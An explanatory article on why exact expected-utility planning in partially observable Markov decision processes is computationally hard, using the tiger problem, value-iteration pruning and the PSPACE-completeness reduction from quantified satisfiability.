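# Why Exact Expected-Utility Maximization Is Intractable in Sequential Decision Problems

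## The decision problem, and what counts as a hard problem

Expected-utility maximization is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence. The chooser assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, weights each utility by the probability that a given choice will lead to that outcome, and picks the choice with the largest weighted sum. In the rule's best-known justification, from the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of consistency axioms chooses as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function.

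The axioms don't address how hard it is to find the best choice. This is trivial for a single bet, but it gets harder when choices come in sequence, because an early choice changes what the agent will later face and know. The agent then has to choose a plan that covers every course events might take. When the number of steps is bounded, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, which almost certainly means that no fast algorithm exists. For several versions with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm exists at all. Both results depend on how the agent's situation is modelled and how difficulty is defined.

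### From one choice to a sequence

Write $\pi$ for a plan, $\omega$ for a complete course of events and $U(\omega)$ for its utility. The expected utility of the plan is

$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{\omega}\Pr(\omega\mid\pi)\,U(\omega).$$

In general, $U$ could be any function of the course of events, and writing it down might take a line for every possible course. The models that complexity theorists study use a much simpler utility, the sum of the numerical rewards the agent collects at each step. This restriction makes the hardness results stronger, because if planning is hard with additive utilities alone, it is at least as hard when other kinds are also allowed.

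The basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R$. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$. The agent sees the current state before it acts. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

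The horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts. With a finite horizon $H$, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

With an infinite horizon, this sum may grow without limit. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The agent then maximizes $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this is also the expected undiscounted total reward for an agent whose run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step.

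A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, and its value is the expected total reward from following it. In an MDP with a finite horizon, the best policy needs to know only the current state and the number of steps left. Dynamic programming finds it by working backwards from the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the best achievable value from state $s$ with $t$ steps to go, and let $V_0(s)=0$. Then

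$$V_t(s)=\max_{a}\left[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V_{t-1}(s')\right].$$

For each step and each state, the procedure tries every action and sums over every possible next state. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) notes that with at most $K$ states, $K$ actions and $K$ steps, the work is of order $K^4$. This is polynomial in $K$, which counts as efficient in complexity theory. So neither chance nor a long run of decisions is enough to make planning hard.

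### When the agent cannot see the state

The difficulty begins with partial observability. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds to an MDP a finite set $\Omega$ of observations and an observation function $O$. The agent starts with a probability distribution $b_0$ over the states. After taking action $a$ and reaching state $s'$, it receives observation $o$ with probability $O(s',a,o)$ but never sees $s'$ itself.

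Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the model with the tiger problem. An agent stands before two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent may also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and reveals the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game resets with the tiger behind a random door.

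The tiger problem has two states (tiger left, tiger right), three actions (open left, open right, listen) and two observations (a growl from the left, a growl from the right). Listening does not change the state. Opening a door produces either growl with probability one half, so the growl is then uninformative. Some definitions, including the one in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026), make the observation depend only on the state. In the tiger problem as it stands, the observation must also depend on the action, because the same state produces an informative growl after listening and an uninformative one after opening a door.

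The agent's history is the sequence of its actions and observations so far, $h_t=(a_0,o_1,a_1,o_2,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$. In a POMDP, a policy maps each history to an action. One policy for the tiger problem is to listen until the growls from one side outnumber those from the other by two, then open the door on the quieter side. That policy is easy to describe, but others may have no short description, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Randomizing its choices would not increase the agent's expected utility, because a randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic policies and cannot have a higher expected utility than the best of them.

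Instead of the raw history, the agent can carry a belief: the probability distribution over hidden states given that history. Suppose its belief is $b$, it takes action $a$ and it observes $o$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief,

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)},$$

where the denominator only makes the new probabilities sum to 1. An agent that begins the tiger problem at 50–50 and hears one growl from the left moves to 85% for "tiger left". The belief holds everything in the history that bears on future reward, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting the rest.

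An agent that kept track of only the most likely state would lose information it needs to choose well. An agent 51% sure that the tiger is on the left and an agent 99% sure of it have the same best guess, but opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of about −44 for the first and about 9 for the second. The model evaluates actions that gather information on the same scale as any others. Listening is better than opening a door when the better-informed choices it allows later are worth more than the penalty for listening.

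A POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The backward recursion still holds, but beliefs form a continuum instead of a short list of states. Even the beliefs an agent can reach may multiply with every step.

### A yes-or-no version of the problem

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, so theorists restate the search for a best policy as a threshold problem: given a POMDP and a rational number $B$, is there a policy whose value is at least $B$? In the strict version, the value must exceed $B$. For the tiger problem with three steps and $B=2$, the answer is yes. An agent that listens twice, then opens a door if the growls agree and listens again if they don't, earns 2.72 on average.

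Anyone who can compute the best value can answer any threshold question by comparing that value with the threshold, so optimization is at least as hard as the threshold problem. The converse nearly holds for finite horizons, because a planner who can answer threshold questions can use binary search to close in on the exact optimum with a modest number of them.

Difficulty means how computing effort grows as the input gets longer, so it depends on how the input is written. Bovy and colleagues follow the usual convention of writing the transition, observation and reward functions and the starting distribution as tables of rational numbers, each a ratio of two binary integers. For the tiger problem, the tables have 32 entries in total: 12 for transitions, 12 for observations, 6 for rewards and 2 for the starting distribution.

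The horizon is written in unary, so a horizon of 1,000 takes up 1,000 marks instead of ten binary digits. In binary, each additional digit would roughly double the number of steps, and merely acting out a policy could take time exponential in the length of the input. With unary notation, any remaining hardness comes from the planning. The tables also make the planner's task easier relative to the input length, because they list every state individually. A robot whose world is described by $n$ on-off features, by contrast, faces $2^n$ states.

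### The classes

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$. Theorists treat the problems in P as the tractable ones. The threshold problem for MDPs is in P.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups, but checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

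PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input length, with no limit on time. It includes all of NP, because a machine can try every certificate in turn and reuse the same memory for each. EXP is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in a polynomial of the input length. It includes PSPACE, because a machine with $m$ bits of memory has only about $2^m$ configurations and would loop forever if it repeated one, so any computation that finishes does so within exponential time. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, with certificates that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

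In a blind MDP, a POMDP in which every state gives the same observation, a deterministic plan is a list of $H$ actions. This list is a short certificate, so the threshold problem is in NP. A policy for a general POMDP, written out in full, has an entry for each of exponentially many histories, so using it as a certificate only shows that the problem is in NEXP. Showing that the problem is in PSPACE takes a cleverer argument.

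Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for Y would yield one for X. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The founding results for sequential decision problems come from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), who proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning with a bounded horizon is NP-complete without observations and PSPACE-complete with partial observations.

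Undecidability is a different kind of obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. This may be easy to determine for particular programs, but no single method works for all of them.

### What is proved and what is only believed

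The classes form a chain,

$$\mathrm{P}\subseteq\mathrm{NP}\subseteq\mathrm{PSPACE}\subseteq\mathrm{EXP}\subseteq\mathrm{NEXP}.$$

Two separations in this chain have been proved. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that sufficiently more time always lets a machine solve more problems, which gives P ≠ EXP. Stephen Cook proved the analogous result for problems with certificates in the early 1970s, which gives NP ≠ NEXP. Because P ≠ EXP, at least one of the inclusions between P and EXP must be strict, but nobody has proved which, or even that P differs from PSPACE.

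The intractability of planning over a bounded horizon therefore depends on the assumption that P ≠ PSPACE. If P equalled PSPACE, an efficient exact planner would exist. Undecidability does not depend on any such assumption. P ≠ PSPACE is also a weaker, and so safer, assumption than P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE, which could hold even if P equalled NP.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) appeared in Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof within his lifetime, by human or machine. A week earlier, amid a run of AI-generated proofs, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". Fortnow's post describes the closest recent result, Anthropic's proof of the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which the Lean software has checked.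 That theorem covers computations that only add and multiply. It leaves the original question open because ordinary algorithms can also manipulate individual bits.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), from the same autumn, refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas with $n$ variables, requires time exponential in $n$. The hypothesis was widely believed, and many lower bounds rested on it, including one for approximate planning in POMDPs. The PSPACE-completeness of planning never depended on it, and the new algorithm does not refute P ≠ NP, because a running time below exponential can still be far above polynomial. Still, the refutation is a reason to keep describing P ≠ PSPACE as believed.

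### Exact answers and worst cases

The threshold problem requires an exact comparison. A policy worth 1.999 fails a threshold of 2, though hardly any agent would care about the difference. Dobson and colleagues therefore separate exact planning, which seeks a policy with the optimal value $V^*$, from approximate planning, which accepts any ε-optimal policy (a policy $\pi$ with $V^\pi\ge V^*-\varepsilon$). Approximate planning needs its own hardness proofs, since an instance of the exact problem might be hard only because the values of two policies differ in the tenth decimal place.

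Completeness is also a worst-case result. If P ≠ PSPACE, every algorithm for the POMDP threshold problem is slow or wrong on some inputs, but those inputs may be very different from the ones that arise in practice. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow observes that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. He treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, no longer as a reason to give up.

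Conversely, an algorithm can be faster in theory but no faster in practice. OpenAI also announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that its algorithm does not improve on exhaustive search for any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

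Hardness in the technical sense is a property of an unbounded family of instances, and it describes how the effort of solving them grows with their size. A single POMDP with a fixed threshold is not hard in this sense, because a program that simply prints the right answer solves it in constant time. The tiger problem, which has two states, is easy to solve over a few steps, but the work of solving it exactly grows as the horizon lengthens.

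## How an exact solver works and why its labour grows

When the agent can see the state, an exact solver only has to fill in a table with a row for each state and a column for each number of steps left. Backward induction, the dynamic programming described above, fills one column per sweep, starting from the end. In *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling put one sweep at the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, so $H$ steps take about $|A||S|^2H$.

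If the doors in the tiger problem were made of glass, a sweep would take 3 × 2² = 12 multiplications, and a thousand steps would take 12,000. The best plan would be to open the safe door every time, which earns 10 per step, or 30 over three steps. With opaque doors, the best three-step plan is worth only 2.72 to an agent that starts with 50–50 odds on where the tiger is, and finding that plan takes a different kind of calculation.

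### Backward induction over beliefs

The solver can still work backwards if it treats beliefs as the states. Let $b^{a,o}$ be the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action $a$ and observation $o$. The best value with $t$ steps to go is

$$V_t(b)=\max_a\left[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_{t-1}(b^{a,o})\right].$$

The first term is the expected immediate reward, and the second averages the value of the next belief over the possible observations. If the agent's model is correct, its beliefs match the true probabilities of being in each state, so the formula doesn't reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state, although Kaelbling and colleagues remark that it seems to. This isn't guaranteed if the model is wrong.

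A belief in the tiger problem is a single number, the probability $p$ that the tiger is on the left. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to the odds, $p/(1-p)$. Each growl from the left multiplies them by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl from the right divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts matters. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is $10p-100(1-p)$, which gives:

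| Growls from the left minus growls from the right | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

On the last step, the agent can open a door or take a reward of −1 for listening. Opening a door is better only when the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. It needs two growls that agree to be that sure.

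This is why the best three-step plan opens a door only if two growls agree, which happens with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Otherwise the agent is back at 50–50 and listens again. With the cost of 2 for the first two steps, and without discounting, the plan is worth

$$-2+0.745\times 6.678+0.255\times(-1)=2.72.$$

With four steps, the best plan is to listen three times and open a door only if all three growls agree. This plan is worth 2.42, less than the best three-step plan, because every action except opening the right door has a negative reward and the agent must act at every step. After two agreeing growls, with two steps left, opening a door at once and then listening has an expected value of 5.68, while listening first and opening only if the third growl agrees has an expected value of 6.62. The solver therefore cannot simply add a step to the best three-step plan, and has to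 recalculate the value of each observation.

### Why a finite list of vectors is enough

There are infinitely many beliefs, so the solver can't keep a table with a row for each. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that, for any finite horizon, the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. This property makes an exact solution possible.

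The explanation uses policy trees. A policy tree has an action at its root and a branch for each observation, and each branch leads to a smaller tree for the remaining steps. It is a complete set of instructions for $t$ steps. If the agent follows a given tree from state $s$, its expected total reward is some number $\alpha(s)$. If it is unsure of the state and has belief $b$, its expected reward is the weighted average $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$, which is linear in $b$. There are only finitely many trees of a given depth, and the best value at $b$ is the largest of their values:

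$$V_t(b)=\max_{\alpha\in\Gamma_t}\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s).$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the list of vectors $\alpha$, one for each tree. With two states, each vector defines a straight line over the interval from 0 to 1, and the value function is the upper outline of these lines. With three states, the lines become planes, and the outline is a bowl with flat facets.

The value function is convex in the agent's belief, bending upwards towards certainty. With one step left in the tiger problem, the value is 10 if the agent knows where the tiger is and −1 if it assigns a probability between 10% and 90% to the tiger being behind the left door. Convexity implies that free information cannot lower expected utility. The agent's present belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold after an observation, weighted by their probabilities. Because the value function is convex, its weighted average over those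 possible beliefs is at least its value at the present belief.

### Building the list and pruning it

Value iteration constructs the list for $t$ steps from the list for $t-1$. The solver picks a first action $a$. For each observation $o$, it picks a vector $\alpha_o$ from the old list to represent what the agent will do if it observes $o$. Together these choices define a new tree, whose vector is

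$$\alpha(s)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_o O(s',a,o)\,\alpha_o(s').$$

In one two-step tree, the agent listens, then opens the right-hand door if it hears a growl from the left and listens again if it hears a growl from the right. The tree's vector lists its value for each position of the tiger. If the tiger is on the left, the value is −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35. If the tiger is on the right, it is −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85.

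There are $|A|$ choices of first action and $|\Gamma_{t-1}|$ choices of vector for each observation, so the new list may have as many as

$$|A|\,|\Gamma_{t-1}|^{|\Omega|}$$

members. The number of observations is in the exponent, which is the source of the explosive growth.

Many of these vectors are not the best at any belief, so the solver can discard them. To test a vector, it solves a linear program (an optimization with a linear objective and linear constraints) to find the belief at which the vector's value exceeds that of every other vector by the largest margin. If that margin isn't positive, the solver discards the vector. A vector can fail this test even if no single alternative is better at every belief, because one may be better at some beliefs and another at the rest. Discarding the vector is also safe at later stages, because any larger tree that contains the discarded tree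 has, at each belief, an equal or better counterpart built from the remaining trees.

In the tiger problem, the one-step list has one vector for each of the three actions, and each vector is best for some beliefs. These three vectors produce 27 two-step candidates. One candidate listens once, then opens the door opposite the growl. It is worth −7.5 wherever the tiger is, while listening twice is worth −2, so the solver discards the first candidate. Five vectors survive, and Kaelbling and colleagues point out that all five begin by listening. Even an agent that knows where the tiger is loses nothing by listening first, since it can collect the prize on the second step instead of the first. The tree that opens the door first has the same vector, and the solver needs only one copy.

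Without pruning, the list would contain a vector for every policy tree. The table compares the number of trees with the number of candidate vectors the solver builds from a pruned list and the number it keeps.

| Steps | Policy trees | Candidates built from the pruned list | Vectors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 147 | 5 |

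The last column need not keep rising. With four steps left, a sufficiently confident agent does best to open a door immediately, since it will have time to listen again and open another. Several of the trees that begin with listening are therefore redundant.

The policy can also stay small when the horizon is long. Kaelbling and colleagues ran value iteration with discounting on the tiger problem for 105 steps, and the structure of the solution stopped changing at step 56. The resulting policy was to listen until one side led by two growls. When they reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five, and the agent needed more memory to keep count. They know of no way to calculate, from a problem's size, an upper limit on the memory its best policy will need.

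### The curse of history and the curse of dimensionality

A policy tree with $h$ levels has $1+|\Omega|+\dots+|\Omega|^{h-1}$ nodes, and any action can go in any node. *Exact Belief State Planning*, a textbook chapter from 2022, gives the resulting number of trees as

$$|A|^{(|\Omega|^h-1)/(|\Omega|-1)}.$$

The number of policy trees grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, because the exponent grows exponentially. With a horizon of ten steps, the tiger problem has $3^{1023}$ policy trees, a number with 489 digits.

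A solver that knows the starting belief can avoid listing whole trees. It can go through the possible histories, working backwards from the longest ones, and keep only the best action at each. In ten steps of the tiger problem, the agent has to choose an action at 12,093,235 histories. That is far fewer than the $3^{1023}$ trees, but each extra step still multiplies the number of histories by about six, because there are six pairings of an action with an observation. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) call this exponential growth the "curse of history" in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*.

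The tiger problem avoids the curse because many of its histories lead to the same belief. The belief depends only on which door has produced more growls since a door was last opened, and by how many. An agent that starts at 50–50 can therefore hold only 19 different beliefs across its ten decision points, and a solver that recognized the repeats would have very little to compute. In other POMDPs, nearly every history may produce a different belief, so recognizing repeats would save little work.

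The curse of dimensionality comes from the number of states. With $n$ states, a belief is a point in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. If a planner approximated that space by allowing only probabilities that are multiples of one tenth, it would have to consider 11 beliefs for two states, 92,378 for ten, and about 20 million for twenty. Dobson and colleagues note that a grid fine enough for a good approximation has exponentially many points, so a planner that replaces histories with a grid of beliefs trades the curse of history for the curse of dimensionality.

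Exact value iteration doesn't use a grid. More states make its vectors longer and its linear programs larger, but they don't by themselves increase the number of policy trees. Pineau and colleagues therefore judge that exact algorithms suffer far more from the curse of history than from the number of states. They note that robots could already update their beliefs in real time with a million states, while computing an exactly optimal policy seemed infeasible for more than a few dozen.

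### What pruning saves, and the sizes solvers reach

How much a solver can prune depends on the problem. *Exact Belief State Planning* gives an example in which a carer must decide whether to feed a baby, sing to it or ignore it, and can observe only whether it is crying. There are 27 two-step plans, as in the tiger problem, but only two survive pruning. If every plan is best at some belief, pruning removes nothing. According to Pineau and colleagues, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the horizon, though in practice good pruning often keeps the number of vectors from growing faster than a single exponential.

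Pruning also takes a lot of computation, because each test is a linear program with a variable for every state and a constraint for every competing vector. In *Improved Vector Pruning in Exact Algorithms for Solving POMDPs*, Hansen and Bowman (2020) cite a 1997 measurement in which these tests took 95% of the solver's running time, and they expect the share to be higher on larger problems.

The simplest solvers also have to build all the candidates before they can prune any. If a robot's sensors can return 28 different observations and only two vectors remain from the previous step, each action still has $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, candidates. Incremental pruning, the method used in the fastest solvers that Hansen and Bowman describe, combines the vectors for the first two observations, prunes the result, adds the vectors for the third, prunes again, and so on. This removes most useless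 combinations before they can multiply.

Ideally, a solver would produce the surviving vectors directly, in time polynomial in the sizes of the problem, the old list and the new list. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that such a method would prove NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly with a small chance of answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes". Few theorists believe the two classes are equal, so a single update can probably be hard even when it produces a short list.

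In the late 1990s, Hansen reported in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* that exact updates were not feasible for problems with more than about ten or fifteen states, actions or observations. By 2020, Hansen and Bowman could run six steps of value iteration on standard test problems with 92, 257 and 284 states. Their new method took about 3.4 hours on the largest problem, while the previous best method took more than ten. In the 257-state problem, a list reached 218,448 vectors. These runs weren't strictly exact because, to keep the lists from growing too fast, the solver also dropped any vector that improved the value by less than a set tolerance.

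*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports exact results for a more general model, in which an adversary picks the starting state from a known list and the policy must do as well as possible in the worst case. The solver examines only beliefs that the agent could reach from those starting states, whereas value iteration covers every possible belief. With a limit of one hour per problem, the solver handled up to 574 reachable states over five steps. Its longest horizon was seven steps, in a problem with 32 states. An ordinary POMDP is the special case with one starting state, so a solver specialized for that case might handle larger problems or longer horizons.

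The horizon had by far the strongest effect on the running time, while the number of states and the number of starting states each had a slight effect. On one robot-navigation problem with 48 states, the solver of Brice and colleagues needed 0.02 seconds to plan two steps ahead and 914 seconds to plan six. Better pruning can let a solver plan a few steps further ahead, but if P ≠ PSPACE, no exact method can keep the running time polynomial on every problem.

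## Finite horizons: why optimal planning is PSPACE-complete

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove PSPACE-completeness by first giving an algorithm that answers the threshold question using only polynomial memory. They then show how to turn logical formulas into POMDPs, so a planner that was fast on every POMDP would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

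### Planning with little memory

Writing out a complete policy takes exponential space, but the threshold question concerns only the value of the best policy. A planner can compute that value without holding the whole policy in memory.

It does so by walking through the tree of histories depth-first. The planner follows one history to the end, backs up to the last branching point, takes the next branch, and so on. Let $w(s)$ be the probability that the observations so far have occurred and the state is now $s$, given the actions taken. This is the agent's belief multiplied by the probability of its observations. With $t$ steps to go, the most that the remaining steps can add to the expected reward is

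$$W_t(w)=\max_a\left[\sum_s w(s)R(s,a)+\sum_o W_{t-1}(w^{a,o})\right],$$

where $W_0=0$ and

$$w^{a,o}(s')=O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,w(s).$$

This is backward induction over beliefs again, without the division in Bayes' rule. The value of the best policy is $W_H(b_0)$.

At each level of the tree, the planner stores the weights $w$, the current action and observation, the running total for that action and the best total so far. When it finishes a branch, it keeps only the branch's maximum value and erases the rest of the branch's data. It can do this because what the agent does after one observation doesn't affect its rewards after a different one. For ten steps of the tiger problem, the planner visits every history but never stores data for more than ten levels at once.

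The stored numbers must also stay short. Suppose $C$ is a common denominator for all the numbers in the input. Each step multiplies a weight by one transition probability and one observation probability, so after $t$ steps the weights are fractions with denominator $C^{2t+1}$. Bovy and colleagues do this calculation for the simpler task of evaluating a given policy. For an input of $N$ bits, $C$ has at most about $N^2$ bits, and the weights at the end of the horizon have on the order of $N^3$ bits. The walk stores at most $N$ weights at each of at most $N$ levels, so it fits in roughly $N^5$ bits.

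If the horizon is written in binary, the tree could have exponentially many levels, and the record kept while searching it would no longer fit in polynomial space. Brice and colleagues know of no result that settles the complexity of this version.

The walk saves memory but takes more time. It visits about $(|A||\Omega|)^H$ histories, and it repeats its work whenever two of them lead to the same belief, because storing earlier beliefs would use up the memory saved. An agent could act optimally by rerunning the walk before every action, but each wait would be exponentially long. The 1987 article gives evidence that even unlimited computation in advance would not make an optimal agent fast.

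Brice and colleagues extended the method to POMDPs in which an adversary picks the starting state. A continuation then has a separate value for each possible starting state, so there may be no single best one to keep. Their algorithm guesses an action at each history, works out the resulting list of values and erases the branch. Savitch's theorem (1970) shows that a systematic search can replace such guessing if the memory is squared. Brice and colleagues also designed a direct version that needs less memory, but they describe it as unfeasibly slow. The solver they ran can use exponential memory.

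### Formulas as games

The hardness proof starts from quantified satisfiability, or QSAT. A QSAT formula contains clauses, each made of true-or-false variables or their negations joined by "or", and it requires every clause to be true. A list of quantifiers comes before the clauses, with either "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀) for each variable.

Take the clauses $(x\lor y)$ and $(\lnot x\lor\lnot y)$, in words "x or y" and "not x or not y". Both are true exactly when $x$ and $y$ have different values. The formula

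$$\forall x\,\exists y\;(x\lor y)\land(\lnot x\lor\lnot y)$$

is true, because whatever $x$ is, $y$ can be the opposite. With the quantifiers in the other order, $\exists y\,\forall x$, it is false, because no single value of $y$ differs from both values of $x$.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) describes QSAT as a game between two players who set the variables in the order of the quantifiers. The first player sets the "exists" variables and tries to make the formula true, while the second sets the "for all" variables and tries to make it false. The quantified formula is true if and only if the first player has a winning strategy, which is a rule for choosing each value based on the values already set that wins however the second player replies.

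Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in 1973 that QSAT is PSPACE-complete. The idea is to describe a long computation by repeatedly cutting it in half. Let $R_k(c,d)$ mean that a machine can get from configuration $c$ to configuration $d$ in at most $2^k$ steps. This holds if there is some midpoint $e$ such that the machine can get from $c$ to $e$ and from $e$ to $d$ in at most $2^{k-1}$ steps each:

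$$R_k(c,d)=\exists e\;\forall (u,v)\in\{(c,e),(e,d)\}\;R_{k-1}(u,v).$$

The "for all" lets one copy of $R_{k-1}$ cover both halves, so each halving lengthens the formula by only a polynomial amount. Writing out both halves would double the formula's length each time. A machine with polynomial memory finishes within exponentially many steps, so a polynomial number of halvings is enough. The formula is true if and only if the machine's answer is "yes".

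### Turning a formula into a planning problem

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis turn a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a POMDP that works as follows.

1. The environment draws one of the $m$ clauses at random, each with probability $1/m$, and hides it from the agent.
2. The variables come up in the order of their quantifiers. The agent's action sets each "exists" variable, and a fair coin sets each "for all" variable. The agent sees every value, but nothing it sees depends on the hidden clause.
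3. At the end, the agent pays a cost of 1 (a reward of −1) if the hidden clause is false. All other rewards are zero.

The threshold question is whether some policy has an expected cost of 0.

For this to be a polynomial-time reduction, the POMDP has to be small. Recording the value of every variable would require $2^n$ states, so the state records only which clause was drawn, which variable has been reached and whether any value so far has made the clause true. This is enough because only the truth of the hidden clause matters, and a clause becomes true as soon as one of its terms does.

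Each pairing of a clause with a variable has six states: the variable is about to be set, has just been set to true or has just been set to false, and in each case the clause is either already true or not. Two final states per clause and a single starting state bring the total to $6mn+2m+1$. A run passes through $2n+2$ states: the starting state, two for each variable and a final one. The printed article mistakenly gives the horizon as $2m+2$ in one place, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis corrected in an *Erratum*.

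If the formula is true, the agent can set the "exists" variables using the first player's winning strategy. Every clause, including the hidden one, is then true for every outcome of the coin flips, so the agent incurs no penalty.

Now suppose some policy has expected cost 0. Costs are never negative, so the agent must avoid the cost in every run with positive probability. Those runs include every sequence of coin flips paired with every choice of hidden clause. The agent sees the same things whichever clause is hidden, so for a given sequence of flips it sets the same values in all $m$ cases, and those values must make all $m$ clauses true. Each of the agent's choices depends only on values already set, so the policy is a winning strategy for the first player, and the formula is true.

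A coin flip can stand in for an opponent because the expected cost must be exactly zero. Normally an agent can accept a bad outcome in a few runs if it does well in the rest, but here any failure with positive probability raises the average above zero. By contrast, Lusena and colleagues note that if all rewards are zero or positive, a planner can determine in polynomial time whether the agent can expect to earn more than zero. The planner only has to find one possible path to a positive reward, because the agent can try to follow that path and loses nothing if it fails.

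### The example worked both ways

For the two clauses above, the construction gives a POMDP with 29 states, two actions and a horizon of 6. The hidden clause and the value of $x$ are both random, so there are four equally likely cases. The table shows the cost in each case under three ways of choosing $y$.

| Hidden clause | $x$ | Always set $y$ to true | Always set $y$ to false | Set $y$ to the opposite of $x$ |
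|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x or y | false | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not x or not y | true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not x or not y | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

When the formula begins $\forall x\,\exists y$, the agent sees $x$ before it chooses $y$. If $x$ is true, the agent still thinks each clause is equally likely to be the hidden one, but it knows that "x or y" is already true and that setting $y$ to false will make "not x or not y" true as well. If $x$ is false, setting $y$ to true makes both clauses true. The best expected cost is therefore 0.

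When the formula begins $\exists y\,\forall x$, the agent has to choose $y$ first, so only the first two policies in the table are available. Each fails in one case out of four. Randomizing between them also fails with probability 1/4, so the agent can't do better than that, and the answer to the threshold question is "no", as it should be for a false formula.

The reduction would fail if the agent could see the clause, because satisfying one known clause is easy. For example, the agent could set $y$ to true for "x or y" and to false for "not x or not y", and it would avoid any penalty even if it had to choose $y$ before $x$. Hiding the clause forces the agent to find values that would satisfy all the clauses.

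### Where the difficulty comes from

Memory is essential to the proof. When the agent chooses $y$ in the $\forall x\,\exists y$ version, it observes only that $y$ has come up, so it has to remember the value of $x$ it saw earlier. A policy that used only the current observation and the time would have to set $y$ the same way whatever $x$ had been, and its expected cost would be 1/4, as if the agent had chosen $y$ first.

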